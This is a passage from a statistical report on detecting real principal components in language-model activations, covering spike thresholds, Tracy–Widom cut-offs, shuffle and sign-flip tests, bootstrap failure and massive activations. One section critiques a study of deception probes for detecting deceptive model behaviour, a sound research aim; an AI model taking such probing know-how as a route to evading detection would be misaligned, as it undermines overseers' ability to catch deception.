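$$\cos^2\varphi = \frac{\ell}{\lambda}\,(u^{\top}w)^2 = \frac{17}{85} \times 0.75 = 0.15.$$

The numerator of the formula for the angle is the accuracy of the scores, and the denominator is the factor by which the sample overstates the eigenvalue. Most of the loss in the running example comes from the denominator. There are only 64 scores to estimate but 4,096 coordinates of v, and the noise in all those coordinates enters the estimated direction.

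The prompts' scores on the first component correlate with their real positions along v at about √0.75 = 0.87, even though the component's direction is 67 degrees off. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) analyzes the scores and the direction separately and covers the case of more dimensions than samples. Its model counts the noise along v as noise rather than as part of a prompt's position, which lowers the squared correlation from 0.75 to 0.71. A plot of these 64 prompts along the first component could therefore show a real ordering, such as easy questions at one end and hard ones at the other, but the component would be a poor choice for steering the model or scoring new prompts.

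### Weaker and stronger spikes

The table applies the formulas to other spikes, still with d = 4096 and n = 64.

| True variance (ℓ) | Share of population variance | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12% | 81 | 0 | 90° |
| 10 | 0.24% | 81.1 | 0.03 | 81° |
| 17 | 0.41% | 85 | 0.15 | 67° |
| 33 | 0.8% | 99 | 0.31 | 56° |
| 65 | 1.6% | 130 | 0.49 | 45° |
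| 257 | 5.9% | 321 | 0.80 | 27° |
| 1,025 | 20% | 1,089 | 0.94 | 14° |

Below the threshold, the limit of the largest sample eigenvalue does not depend on the spike. It is 81 for a spike of 5, a spike of 8, or no spike. The leading sample eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to v, as a random direction would be.

The eigenvalue formula still returns a number in this range, and the number is wrong. For ℓ = 5 it gives 5 × (1 + 64/4) = 85, exactly the same as for ℓ = 17. Anyone working backwards from an observed eigenvalue of 85 will find both solutions and has to discard the smaller one. (A later section, on shrinkage, uses this inversion to correct inflated eigenvalues.)

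A spike's eigenvalue and the accuracy of its estimated direction both change gradually at the threshold. A spike of 10 is detectable in principle, but its eigenvalue is only 0.1 above the edge and its estimated direction is 81 degrees off. With 64 prompts, the change is even less abrupt than the formulas suggest. Baik and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of spikes very close to the threshold follow distributions between those for noise and those for clear outliers, and the width of this zone shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Treating a spike of 8.5 as hidden and one of 9.5 as visible therefore makes little sense.

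When several spikes have different sizes, the formulas apply to each one separately. The population has no preferred axes within the subspace spanned by equal spikes, so Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi measure how much of a sample eigenvector lies in that subspace. If two task directions have nearly the same variance, the sample eigenvectors can be thorough mixtures of them, so interpreting the second and third components individually is risky when their eigenvalues are close.

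### When the dimension grows and the sample doesn't

These results assume that n grows along with d. With 64 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the setting Jung and Marron studied, in which n stays fixed and d grows without limit, is arguably just as suitable. In that setting, γ also grows, so the threshold eventually exceeds any spike of fixed size. To remain detectable, the spike must grow fast enough as d increases.

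As the previous section described, G₀ approaches γ times the identity matrix in this setting. If the spike is large compared with the remaining spread of the noise eigenvalues, w lines up with u and the formula for the angle reduces to about

$$\cos^2\varphi \approx \frac{\ell}{\ell + \gamma}.$$

With n fixed, γ is proportional to d. If ℓ grows faster than d, the angle goes to zero, so the leading sample eigenvector is consistent. If ℓ grows more slowly than d, the angle goes to 90 degrees, which Jung and Marron call strong inconsistency. They proved both results, and also found that when several large spikes grow at the same rate, the sample recovers the subspace they span but not the individual directions. If ℓ grows exactly in proportion to d, the angle settles between zero and 90 degrees, at a value that depends on which prompts were sampled.

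Accurate scores require ℓ to be large compared with √γ, which is a much weaker requirement than the one for an accurate direction. If a spike grows faster than √d but more slowly than d, the scores become exact while the estimated direction becomes useless.

For the running example, the approximation gives 17/81 = 0.21 instead of 0.15 because it ignores the spread of the noise eigenvalues. It is less accurate near the threshold, where it gives 0.12 for a spike of 9 although the correct value is zero. For a spike of 257, both formulas give 0.80. *Asymptotics of empirical eigenstructure for high dimensional spiked covariance* (Wang and Fan, 2017) extends Paul's results to a single framework that allows the spikes to grow with the dimension, so it covers both settings.

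A real model has a fixed d, so "growing faster than d" becomes a comparison of sizes, and the direction is accurate when ℓ is much larger than d/n. A feature can meet this condition even if its effect on each coordinate is small. If a single feature adds 10% to the variance of every coordinate, the added variance over 4,096 coordinates is about 410, or 9% of the population variance, and 64 prompts are enough to recover the direction to within about 22 degrees. The features that can be found from a small sample are therefore those that affect many coordinates at once. A feature that adds the same 10% to only forty coordinates contributes a variance of 4, which is too small to detect.

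### Two misstated thresholds

In this report, ℓ is the total variance along v, including noise. Many papers count only the variance that the signal adds to the noise, which is ℓ − 1 here. The threshold for this added variance is √γ, which is 8 in the running example, while the threshold for ℓ is 9. Two recent works on model activations mix up the two conventions.

Ettori defines the strength of a spike as the variance it adds to σ², but gives the threshold as σ²(1 + √γ), which is the threshold for the total variance. The correct threshold for the added variance is σ²√γ. The error is minor at γ = 64, where the stated threshold is 9σ² instead of 8σ². It is serious when there are many samples per dimension. At γ = 0.01, the stated threshold is 1.1σ² instead of 0.1σ².

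The other case is *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defense against manipulated images for models that take both images and text. The main text gives the correct threshold for added variance, σ²√γ, but a theorem in the appendix instead requires the added variance divided by σ² to exceed (1 + √γ)². That is the bulk edge for sample eigenvalues, 81 in the running example, and the theorem wrongly applies it to a population quantity. By this criterion the spike of 17 would be far too weak to detect, even though the variance it adds, 16, is twice the correct threshold.

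A quick way to catch mistakes of this kind is to put the threshold into the eigenvalue formula. The result must equal the bulk edge, because the largest eigenvalue changes continuously as the spike crosses the threshold. Here the threshold is a total variance of 9, which gives 9 × (1 + 64/8) = 81, the bulk edge. The appendix's formula gives about 146 at its own threshold, which would require the largest eigenvalue to jump from 81 to 146 there.

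Neither slip should change what the two methods select, because both correctly compare sample eigenvalues with the edge for sample eigenvalues. A more serious error in the EigenShield appendix is the claim that the sample eigenvector of an outlier converges to the true direction. With γ fixed, this is false for every finite spike. At γ = 64, even a spike at the appendix's excessive threshold of 81 would have a sample eigenvector 42 degrees from the true direction. Both methods project activations onto the eigenvectors of outliers and treat the result as signal. That would be nearly right with far more activation vectors than dimensions, but with 64 vectors and a spike of 17, the projection would keep only 15% of the spike's extra variance.

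## Which tests can tell a real eigenvalue from noise?

In the running example, the leading sample eigenvalue is about 85 when the real direction is present and about 80 when there is only noise, which is too close to tell apart reliably on a plot. A test compares the observed eigenvalue with the null distribution, which describes how the leading eigenvalue would vary from sample to sample if there were no real direction to find. Researchers can get this distribution from a formula or from scrambled copies of the data, or they can avoid most of the problem by measuring variance on fresh prompts. These methods rule out different kinds of structure, so two tests can disagree about the same activations without either being wrong.

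### The bulk edge plus a margin

The largest noise eigenvalue varies around the bulk edge, so a cut-off needs a margin. Johnstone derived the margin for normally distributed noise. Subtract a centre μ from the largest eigenvalue, divide by a scale s, and the result approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a fixed curve with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. For σ² = 1 and d larger than n, the constants are

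$$\mu = \frac{(\sqrt{d-1}+\sqrt{n})^2}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{d-1}+\sqrt{n}}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d-1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In the running example, μ = 81.0 and s = 0.585. Since 95% of the Tracy–Widom distribution lies below 0.98 and 99% lies below 2.02, the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds 81.6 in 5% of samples and 82.2 in 1%. The spike of 17 gives an eigenvalue of 85 with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so it should exceed the 5% cut-off of 81.6 in roughly nine samples out of ten.

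The approximation works even for small matrices. In Johnstone's simulations, noise exceeded the 5% cut-off in 5.2% of 5 × 5 matrices and 4.0% of 5 × 20 matrices.

Kritchman and Nadler (2008), in *Determining the number of components in a factor model*, count directions by comparing the largest eigenvalue with the cut-off, then the second largest, and so on. The procedure stops at the first eigenvalue that fails, and the estimate is the number that passed (*Estimation of the Number of Spikes, Possibly Equal, in the High-Dimensional Case*, 2011). The Weizmann Institute's software page for the test, *Rank Estimation in Linear Mixture Models*, suggests a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which puts the cut-off at about 82.9 in the running example.

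The main difficulty is estimating the noise variance σ², which multiplies the whole cut-off. The 5% cut-off is only 1.6% above the average largest eigenvalue of pure noise, so underestimating σ² by that much removes the margin. The obvious estimate, which removes the leading eigenvalue and averages the remaining variance over the remaining directions, is too low by about this amount. In the running example, the total sample variance averages 4,112. Removing the leading eigenvalue of 85 leaves 4,027 for 4,095 directions, or 0.983 each, when the true σ² is 1. This lowers the cut-off for the next eigenvalue from 81.6 to 80.2, which the largest eigenvalue of pure noise exceeds about half the time.

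Kritchman and Nadler correct this by estimating how much of each leading eigenvalue is noise. Here only 17 of the 85 belongs to the real direction. Adding the other 68 back to the noise total gives 4,095 across 4,095 directions, so the estimate of σ² is exactly 1. In practice the 68 is unknown, so the method solves for it and σ² together. A smaller bias remains, according to *Source Enumeration via RMT Estimator Based on Linear Shrinkage Estimation* (2020). When the method tests an eigenvalue, it estimates σ² as though that eigenvalue were signal. If the eigenvalue is noise, this estimate is too low, so the method tends to count too many directions.

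The test also assumes that noise variance is equal in every direction, so a large eigenvalue may only show that this assumption is false. In Johnstone's speech recordings, the fourth eigenvalue, the first after the three obvious ones, was 3,447, nearly twice the 1% cut-off of 1,768. The same argument applied to the eigenvalues down to the twelfth. Johnstone concluded that the variances were unequal, which is a much weaker claim than that there are twelve separate sources of variation. Activations will probably produce the same result, because their background variances differ widely.

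Some tests don't require knowing σ² or assuming equal variances. A statistic due to Onatski divides the gap between the first and second eigenvalues by the gap between the second and third, so σ² cancels. Ding and Yang (2020), in *Tracy-Widom distribution for heterogeneous Gram matrices with applications in signal detection*, also use only the largest few singular values and prove a Tracy–Widom law for noise whose variance can differ from entry to entry.

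Prior knowledge can make any of these tests more sensitive. Kritchman and Nadler show that if a researcher can project the data onto k dimensions without losing the signal, the added variance needed for detection falls from σ²√(d/n) to σ²√(k/n). Projecting the running example onto 256 suitable dimensions would lower the required variance from 8 to 2. The researcher has to choose those dimensions without looking at the 64 prompts, or the projection would favour the noise in that sample.

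### Shuffling each coordinate

Parallel analysis replaces the formula with scrambled copies of the data. The psychologist John Horn proposed it in 1965. He simulated independent variables with the same variances as the real ones and compared the real eigenvalues with the average simulated ones. Later versions usually use the 95th percentile of the simulated eigenvalues instead of the average, as *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) explains.

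The common modern version, due to Buja and Eyuboglu, shuffles the data directly. The matrix X has one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. The test shuffles the 64 values within each of the 4,096 columns, using a different random order for each column. Each coordinate keeps its mean and variance, but the coordinates no longer rise and fall together. The test then computes the eigenvalues and repeats the process many times. If the real leading eigenvalue exceeds the chosen percentile of the shuffled leading eigenvalues, the test keeps that component and compares the second eigenvalue with the shuffled second eigenvalues. It continues this way until an eigenvalue fails.

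In *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, Dobriban (2017) supplied the theory that parallel analysis had long lacked. He proved that the method keeps directions clearly above the noise and rejects those clearly below it. This works because shuffling spreads a real direction's contribution thinly over many directions, so that it resembles noise, while leaving independent noise statistically unchanged. The proof covers the case where d grows much faster than n, which suits small task samples, but it requires each real direction to involve more than a few coordinates.

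The last condition matters because shuffling a column doesn't change its variance. If the spike of 17 were a single coordinate, every shuffled copy would contain the same high-variance coordinate and would also have a leading eigenvalue near 85, so the test would not detect the spike. That result is correct when testing whether coordinates vary together, but not when testing whether any direction has unusually large variance.

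Strong directions can also hide weaker ones, which statisticians call shadowing. Suppose the population has two spikes, of 257 and 17, each spread evenly over all coordinates. Shuffling turns their 272 units of added variance into noise, which raises the noise variance by 6.6% and moves the bulk edge from 81 to 86, above the weaker direction's eigenvalue of 85. Removing the strong component before shuffling lowers the edge again, but it also removes the noise that component had absorbed, so the edge is then too low.

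Parallel analysis more often keeps too many components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites a 1986 simulation study by Zwick and Velicer in which the method was consistently accurate, but about 65% of its errors were overestimates. The overestimate can be large when some prompts are noisier than others. Suppose half of the 64 prompts have noise variance 0.5, half have 1.5, and there is no real direction. The noisier prompts alone give 32 eigenvalues between about 80 and 114. Shuffling mixes the two kinds of prompt, so every row of a shuffled copy has an average variance of 1, and the copy's largest eigenvalue is about 81. Parallel analysis would therefore keep around 32 components that are pure noise.

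Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2026), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, demonstrate the problem on a matrix with one real component, where shuffling the entries within each column leads to a count of eleven. The noise is weakest in the upper left of the matrix, strongest in the lower left and moderate on the right. They also prove that the eigenvalues of shuffled noise follow the distribution for noise whose variance is averaged within each column.

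### Flipping the sign of every entry

Hong and colleagues keep the structure of parallel analysis but scramble the data differently. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a number of trials T and a quantile q.
2. In each trial, go through every entry of X and reverse its sign with probability one half, independently of all the others. Record the singular values of the result.
3. Compute the singular values of X itself.
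4. Starting with the largest, keep each component whose singular value exceeds the q-quantile of the flipped ones, and stop at the first that doesn't.

Step 4 can make the comparison in two ways. Pairwise comparison tests each singular value against the flipped singular values in the same position, such as the third against the flipped thirds. Upper-edge comparison tests every singular value against the largest flipped ones, so it never keeps more components than pairwise comparison and is safer when false positives would do serious harm.

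Flipping an entry's sign doesn't change its size, so a noisy prompt stays noisy in every flipped copy. Sign flipping therefore counts one component in the example where shuffling counted eleven. The flips still destroy a real direction's pattern, as long as no single coordinate or prompt dominates it. Shadowing can still occur, but in simulations Hong and colleagues saw it only when one signal was much stronger than the rest.

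The false-positive guarantee needs only a short argument. Suppose X is pure noise with independent entries, each as likely to be positive as negative at any given size. Flipping signs then yields another equally likely matrix, so the original has no special place among the T + 1 matrices. The chance that it has the largest leading singular value of all is at most 1/(T + 1). For a general quantile, the chance of keeping any component when none is real is at most

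$$1 - \frac{\lfloor qT \rfloor}{T+1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 19 and q = 1, which requires the original to beat all 19 flipped copies, the bound is 1 − 19/20 = 5%. Using the 95th percentile of 19 copies instead gives 1 − 18/20 = 10%, which is an easy mistake to make. The bound holds at any sample size and needs no estimate of σ².

Centring makes the argument only approximate, and the error matters with so few prompts. Subtracting the mean makes each column sum to zero, which lowers the variance of the entries by 1/64 and leaves noise in only 63 independent combinations of prompts. The flipped copies keep the lower variance but spread it over all 64 combinations. In the running example, the average leading noise eigenvalue is about 80.1 for the original and 79.0 for the flipped copies. By the Tracy–Widom approximation, a nominal 5% test would give false positives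 about 40% of the time. Multiplying the flipped eigenvalues by 64/63 fixes this and leaves the test slightly conservative. Shuffling avoids the problem because a shuffled column still sums to zero.

Hong and colleagues ran simulations with 60 observations in 5,000 dimensions, close to the running example. On pure noise of equal variance, shuffling and flipping each gave a false positive in 1 of 100 runs. A method that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law and adds a Tracy–Widom margin gave false positives in 4 runs, and three other recent methods gave them in every run. When the noise variance differed from block to block, flipping remained accurate but shuffling did not.

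In Hong and colleagues' example with real data, 5,000 quasar spectra at 1,081 wavelengths, the number of components depended heavily on the method. Sign flips gave four with pairwise comparison and two with upper-edge comparison. Shuffling gave 133 with pairwise comparison and one with upper-edge comparison. The Marchenko–Pastur fit gave 168. Nobody knows the true number, though they consider counts above 100 unlikely given the plot of singular values.

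The flips assume that noise entries are independent. If groups of prompts or coordinates share noise, flipping entries separately destroys that shared noise, so the null eigenvalues are too low and too many eigenvalues pass the test. Hong and colleagues handle this by flipping whole blocks of entries together, which works if the blocks are known, as with tokens from one prompt. Correlations among a model's coordinates don't fall into such simple blocks, so a positive result from entrywise flips may show only that the coordinates are correlated, as they would be on any text.

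### Variance on held-out prompts

All the tests so far evaluate a direction on the same prompts that were used to choose it. A held-out test instead computes the leading eigenvector from one set of prompts, projects the activations of other prompts onto it, and measures the variance of the projections.

In the running example, the estimated direction has an in-sample variance of 85 and, as calculated earlier, an expected variance of 1 + 16 × 0.15 = 3.4 on held-out prompts. A direction estimated from pure noise would have an in-sample variance of about 80 and a held-out variance of 1. The estimated direction's variance is only 6% higher than that of noise in-sample, but more than three times as high on held-out prompts. With 16 held-out prompts, a normally distributed projection with true variance 1 would have a sample variance above 1.67 only 5% of the time.

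The 3.4 is the relevant number for anyone who plans to use the estimated direction on new prompts, but it isn't an estimate of the real direction's variance, which is 17.

Holding out prompts for testing makes the estimated direction less accurate. If the 64 prompts have to cover both estimation and testing, training on 48 lowers the squared cosine to 0.105 and the expected held-out variance to 2.7. An even split lowers them to 0.056 and 1.9. Rotating the held-out group uses every prompt, but the rotations share prompts, so their results don't count as independent tests.

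An even split also allows a different check, which is to compare the leading directions of the two halves. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of zero give or take 1/64, or 0.016. The two halves of the running example should have a cosine of about 0.056, which is 3.6 times that. The directions are 87 degrees apart and yet agree far more closely than chance would allow. (This calculation assumes equal-variance noise. If a few background directions have large variance on all text, the two halves will agree on those.)

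A held-out variance test works without normally distributed noise or a known bulk edge, but it needs a baseline, such as the average held-out variance per direction, and held-out prompts that are really new. If "The capital of France is" appears in one group and "France's capital is" in the other, a direction that reflects France will pass the test. Tokens from one prompt must also stay on the same side of the split.

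Researchers sometimes hold out data for one step of an analysis but not another. *ParaGeo* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies how a speech model represents 80 styles of delivery across eight sentences. The researchers reduced the activations to 16 dimensions and predicted the style of recordings of one sentence from the other seven, with an accuracy of 9.5% against 1.25% by chance. They chose the 16 dimensions using all eight sentences, including the one held out for prediction. That choice didn't use the style labels, so shuffling the labels within each sentence still gives a fair null, and none of 1,000 shuffles matched the real accuracy. However, the shuffle test doesn't check the 62% of variance that the 16 components explain, which was measured on the same data used to choose them. Liu and colleagues list fitting the dimensions on training data alone as future work.

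### Why bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap is a standard way to put an interval around an estimate. We draw 64 prompts from the original 64 with replacement, recompute the leading eigenvalue, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This works when there are many more prompts than dimensions but fails badly when there are far fewer.

Bootstrap intervals for the leading eigenvalue fail because resampling repeats prompts. In a typical resample, about 37% of the prompts are missing and others appear two, three or four times. Noise vectors from different prompts are nearly perpendicular, so in the running example a prompt drawn once contributes an eigenvalue of about 64, and one drawn four times contributes about 256. The leading bootstrap eigenvalue therefore depends mostly on how many times the most repeated prompt was drawn, and it varies between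 roughly 192, 256 and 320. The original sample's leading eigenvalue was about 80, and the population's is 1. Bootstrap intervals for directions also fail, because the leading eigenvector of each resample points mostly towards the most repeated prompt's noise vector.

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, show that the bootstrap already fails when d is well below n. They simulated 1,000 normally distributed vectors with equal variance in every direction. The bootstrap overstated the variance of the largest eigenvalue about fourfold with 100 dimensions and up to 60-fold with 500. It overestimated the eigenvalue's bias for some populations and underestimated it for others.

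Neither of the usual bootstrap intervals works well. Intervals that take percentiles of the bootstrap results rarely contain the true eigenvalue unless it is very large. Intervals that add and subtract a multiple of the bootstrap standard error often contain it, but only because they are far too wide. These wide intervals also often contain 1 when the true eigenvalue is larger, so using them as a test misses real directions.

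El Karoui and Purdom explain the bootstrap's failure geometrically. Resampling is equivalent to giving each prompt a random weight, which effectively makes some vectors longer than others and so changes the distribution of the eigenvalues. They also prove that the bootstrap works for a few distinct eigenvalues that are far larger than the rest, because the problem is then effectively low-dimensional. Bootstrap intervals are therefore most trustworthy for components that are already easy to tell from noise.

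Randomly subsampling prompts without replacement avoids the duplicates but changes the aspect ratio. With 54 prompts instead of 64, the bulk edge rises from 81 to 94. An interval built from such subsamples would still be centred on the wrong value.

### A test that could not find a dominant component

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows how a scrambling test can go wrong. Kumar tested Google's Gemma 3 models on three datasets, each pairing honest with deceptive behaviour. He or she applied PCA to vectors of activation differences and compared the eigenvalues with a null distribution from "1,000 sign-flip permutations". A component counted as significant if its eigenvalue exceeded the null's 95th percentile.

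No component passed the test for any dataset or model. One that failed held 86.7% of the variance in 800 role-play vectors from the 4-billion-parameter model, which has d = 2560. For equal-variance noise, γ = 2560/800 = 3.2 and the bulk edge is (1 + √3.2)² = 7.8, so the leading component would hold 7.8/2560, or about 0.3%, of the variance. The observed share is nearly 300 times larger. Yet the ratio of the real eigenvalue to the null's 95th percentile was 0.998, so the flipped data must have had almost the same leading eigenvalue as the real data.

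Flipping whole rows would have this effect. Reversing the sign of a prompt's entire vector multiplies X on the left by a diagonal matrix D whose entries are 1 or −1. Since D² is the identity,

$$(DX)^{\top}(DX) = X^{\top}D^2X = X^{\top}X.$$

Flipping the signs of whole rows leaves the eigenvalues and eigenvectors unchanged, so no component can pass the test, however strong it is. If the analysis centres the vectors after flipping, the null can exceed the real value. The difference vectors probably have a nonzero mean, which centring removes from the original data, but random flips turn that mean into variance that centring can't remove. This could explain ratios well below 1, such as the 0.80 for another dataset on the same model. Whole-row flips are a sensible way to test whether the mean difference is zero, but they can't test the covariance.

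Entrywise flips could also give a ratio near 1 if one coordinate dominates. They don't change the square of any entry, so each coordinate keeps its sum of squares. If a single coordinate held 86% of the total, every flipped copy would have a leading eigenvalue of at least 86% of the total. Language models often have a few coordinates with enormous values (see the next section).

Kumar doesn't specify whether the flips applied to rows or to entries, so the cause is still unclear. If the 1,000 null eigenvalues are identical up to rounding, the flips applied to whole rows and the vectors weren't centred afterwards. If the eigenvalues vary and the leading eigenvector lies almost entirely along one coordinate, that coordinate is the likely cause.

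Kumar interprets the result as evidence that deception is spread over many features, each too weak to detect individually. The eigenvalue test doesn't support this, because a component with 86.7% of the variance is not weak compared with sampling noise. The component may still have nothing to do with deception, since a large eigenvalue shows only that the difference vectors vary greatly in one direction.

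Adding a known signal to the data would have exposed the problem. A signal with a variance of 65 along a random direction, added to noise like that of the running example, produces an eigenvalue of 130. Any working test should detect it, but a test based on whole-row flips would miss it every time.

### Testing many layers and heads at once

Researchers rarely test just one matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. Testing all 1,024 heads at the 5% level would give about 51 positives even if no head had any structure. Testing only the layer with the most striking eigenvalue also makes false positives more likely, because choosing it requires looking at every layer.

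A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,024 heads, the threshold for each head falls to about 0.005%. The smallest false-positive bound attainable with T flipped copies is 1/(T + 1), so meeting that threshold takes at least 20,479 copies per head.

Comparing each eigenvalue of the real data with the null distribution of the maximum takes far fewer trials. Each trial scrambles the data for every layer or head, computes all the leading eigenvalues, and records only the largest. With 19 trials, if there is no structure anywhere, the chance that any real eigenvalue exceeds all 19 recorded maxima is at most 5%, however many heads there are.

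Activations are larger in some layers than in others, so with raw eigenvalues the same layer would set the maximum every time. Layers can be put on a common scale by subtracting the mean of each layer's leading eigenvalues and dividing by their standard deviation, with both computed over the real and scrambled versions together. Nineteen scrambled copies are too few for a stable standard deviation, so 999 is better, with the 950th-smallest maximum as the 5% cut-off.

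The scrambling should also preserve the relationship between layers. The same prompts pass through every layer, and a coordinate's value in one layer largely carries over into the next. Using the same sign flips at every layer keeps this relationship intact, because each coordinate of a prompt then flips as one block across all layers.

Correcting for the search reduces sensitivity only slightly when the null distribution is narrow. For 32 layers that each resemble the running example, the Bonferroni correction raises the Tracy–Widom cut-off from 81.6 to about 82.8. A spike of 17 would still be detected in roughly four samples out of five.

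Upper-edge comparison applies the same idea to the components of a single matrix, since it sets every component against the largest scrambled eigenvalue.

For an exploratory search, a weaker guarantee may be enough. Liu and colleagues compared six vocal styles in pairs, which gave 15 contrasts, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant to 5%. All 15 contrasts passed. A list of 100 heads chosen this way would contain about five false positives on average, which is acceptable for deciding where to look next but not for a claim about one particular head.

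## What if activations do not behave like the noise model?

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes noise that has the same variance in every direction and is independent from one activation vector to the next. Activations break these assumptions in at least four ways. Their background variance differs widely between directions, a few coordinates take very large values, some vectors are much longer than others, and tokens from the same prompt resemble each other. Most of these violations produce false positives, but some hide real directions, and the same violation can have either effect depending on the test.

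### A background that decays slowly

On ordinary text, the eigenvalues of an activation covariance fall off gradually. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters and pooled the activations at every token position of a held-out text sample. They fitted a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−α), to parts of the spectrum between ranks 100 and 800. Early in training, α ranged from about 0.6 to 1. Models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had different spectra, so there is no standard background curve.

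An exponent in this range means that the variance is widely spread. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which fits the same kind of curve to feed-forward layers, reports a sharp transition at α = 1.2, with fewer than 10% of directions holding 80% of the variance above it and at least half needed below it. Summing the power law directly gives a smoother change. With 768 directions, holding 80% of the variance takes 8% of them at α = 1.2, 24% at α = 1 and 52% at α = 0.7.

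Suppose the background variances in the running example followed a power law with α = 0.8 over all 4,096 directions, with an average of 1. This extends the fitted range to rank 1, which is a guess. The largest background variance would be 187, and 19 background directions would exceed the spike's variance of 17. With 64 prompts, the leading sample eigenvalue would be around 250, three times the noise edge of 81, even with no contribution from the task.

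### Silverstein's equation

The Marchenko–Pastur law has a generalised form for populations with unequal variances. Let τ₁, …, τ_d be the eigenvalues of the background covariance, and let h be the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the n eigenvalues μ of the matrix of inner products, as in the derivation of the detection threshold. Outside the bulk, λ and h satisfy Silverstein's equation:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{h} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j h}.$$

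If every τ equals 1, the sum reduces to γ/(1 − h), which gives the ordinary law. As h increases from zero towards 1 divided by the largest τ, λ falls to a minimum and then rises. That minimum is the upper edge of the bulk, and the value of 1/h there is the detection threshold for an additional spike.

For example, let 256 of the 4,096 directions have variance 8.5 and the other 3,840 have variance 0.5. The average is still 1. With n = 64 the equation becomes

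$$\lambda = \frac{1}{h} + \frac{34}{1-8.5h} + \frac{30}{1-0.5h},$$

and its minimum is at h = 0.0389, where λ = 107. The background alone therefore produces sample eigenvalues up to 107. A researcher who assumes a single noise variance of 1 would put the edge at 81 and count about a dozen ordinary background directions as outliers. Estimating σ² from the median eigenvalue makes this slightly worse, because the median is a little lower than for equal-variance noise. It gives σ² = 0.96 and about 15 false outliers.

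No choice of σ² solves the problem. Raising it to 1.32 would move the assumed edge to 107, but the true bulk also extends much lower than the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, so the fitted curve would have the wrong shape.

Unequal variance also makes real directions harder to find. The detection threshold in this example is 1/0.0389, or about 26, compared with 9 for equal-variance noise. The spike of 17 is below this threshold, so it produces no separate eigenvalue even though it has twice the variance of the noisiest background direction.

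Shuffling each coordinate helps only if the high-variance directions are individual coordinates. If each of the 256 directions mixes many coordinates, all the coordinates have similar variances, so the shuffled copies again have an edge near 81. Flipping the sign of every entry fails for the same reason.

Another option is to fit a distribution of variances instead of a single variance. BEMA, one of the methods that Hong and colleagues tested, assumes that the variances of the coordinates follow a gamma distribution, estimates its parameters from the bulk, and derives a cut-off. BEMA doesn't allow for noise that also varies between observations, and when they added this variation, BEMA missed the real component at high levels of it. The fit is also less reliable with a small sample, because 63 eigenvalues have to determine the shape of a spectrum with 4,096. It is usually better to estimate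 the background from a large sample of other text, as a later section describes.

### A few coordinates with enormous values

In most language models, a handful of coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The usual criterion for these "massive activations" is an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for the same token. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 recent models and found massive activations in 20 of them. Across the models, the largest value ranged from the low hundreds to about 700,000.

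The number of parameters predicted this maximum poorly. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, had maximums 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. Repeating the measurement on 1,000 texts gave a similar maximum each time, so a researcher can check a model once and reuse the result. Scale doesn't make these values inevitable, either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who changed the optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers.

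The effect of massive activations on a covariance matrix depends on which tokens are in the sample. They usually occur at a single token position, often the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the size and direction of the affected vector stay nearly the same across inputs and tasks. A constant coordinate adds to the mean but not to the covariance, so centring removes it.

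Pooling tokens lets a few extreme activations dominate the covariance again. Suppose there are 64 prompts of 100 tokens each, and the token at one special position in each prompt has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, while everything else has variance 1. That coordinate gains a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, while the other 4,095 coordinates have a total variance of 4,095. The first principal component then holds about 71% of the variance and only distinguishes tokens at the special position from the rest.

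Taking one vector per prompt at the special position isn't safe either. If the value is 8,000 and its standard deviation between prompts is just 1% of that, or 80, its variance is 6,400, which again exceeds the total variance of all the other coordinates.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, observed this kind of concentration in real models. They collected activations at selected words in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count dropped suddenly, and a few components explained as much as 95% of the variance. In BERT, Llama and several others, the count declined gradually with depth. The sudden drops coincided with very large coordinates, of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Linear classifiers could still predict grammatical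 features such as tense from the middle layers with high accuracy, so the models had not discarded this information.

A test based on the bulk edge will report such a coordinate as a strong direction. Shuffling and sign flipping err the other way, because the scrambled copies keep the large coordinate. The first component fails the test, and the procedure stops before reaching any weaker task directions. This may also be relevant to the word-pair experiments of Lee and Vijayan, who pooled tokens and had the least success in changing the answers of gemma-3-27b-it. That model has the largest activations in Chen and colleagues' survey. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two are connected.

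The simplest remedy is to leave out the special positions or the few affected coordinates. Dropping those coordinates loses almost nothing when 4,090 others remain. Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 also works, but it gives coordinates that vary little as much weight as those that vary a lot, which changes which directions rank highest. These changes apply only to the analysis. The running model may depend on the affected values, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that deleting them from it can hurt its performance.

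### Prompts whose vectors differ in length

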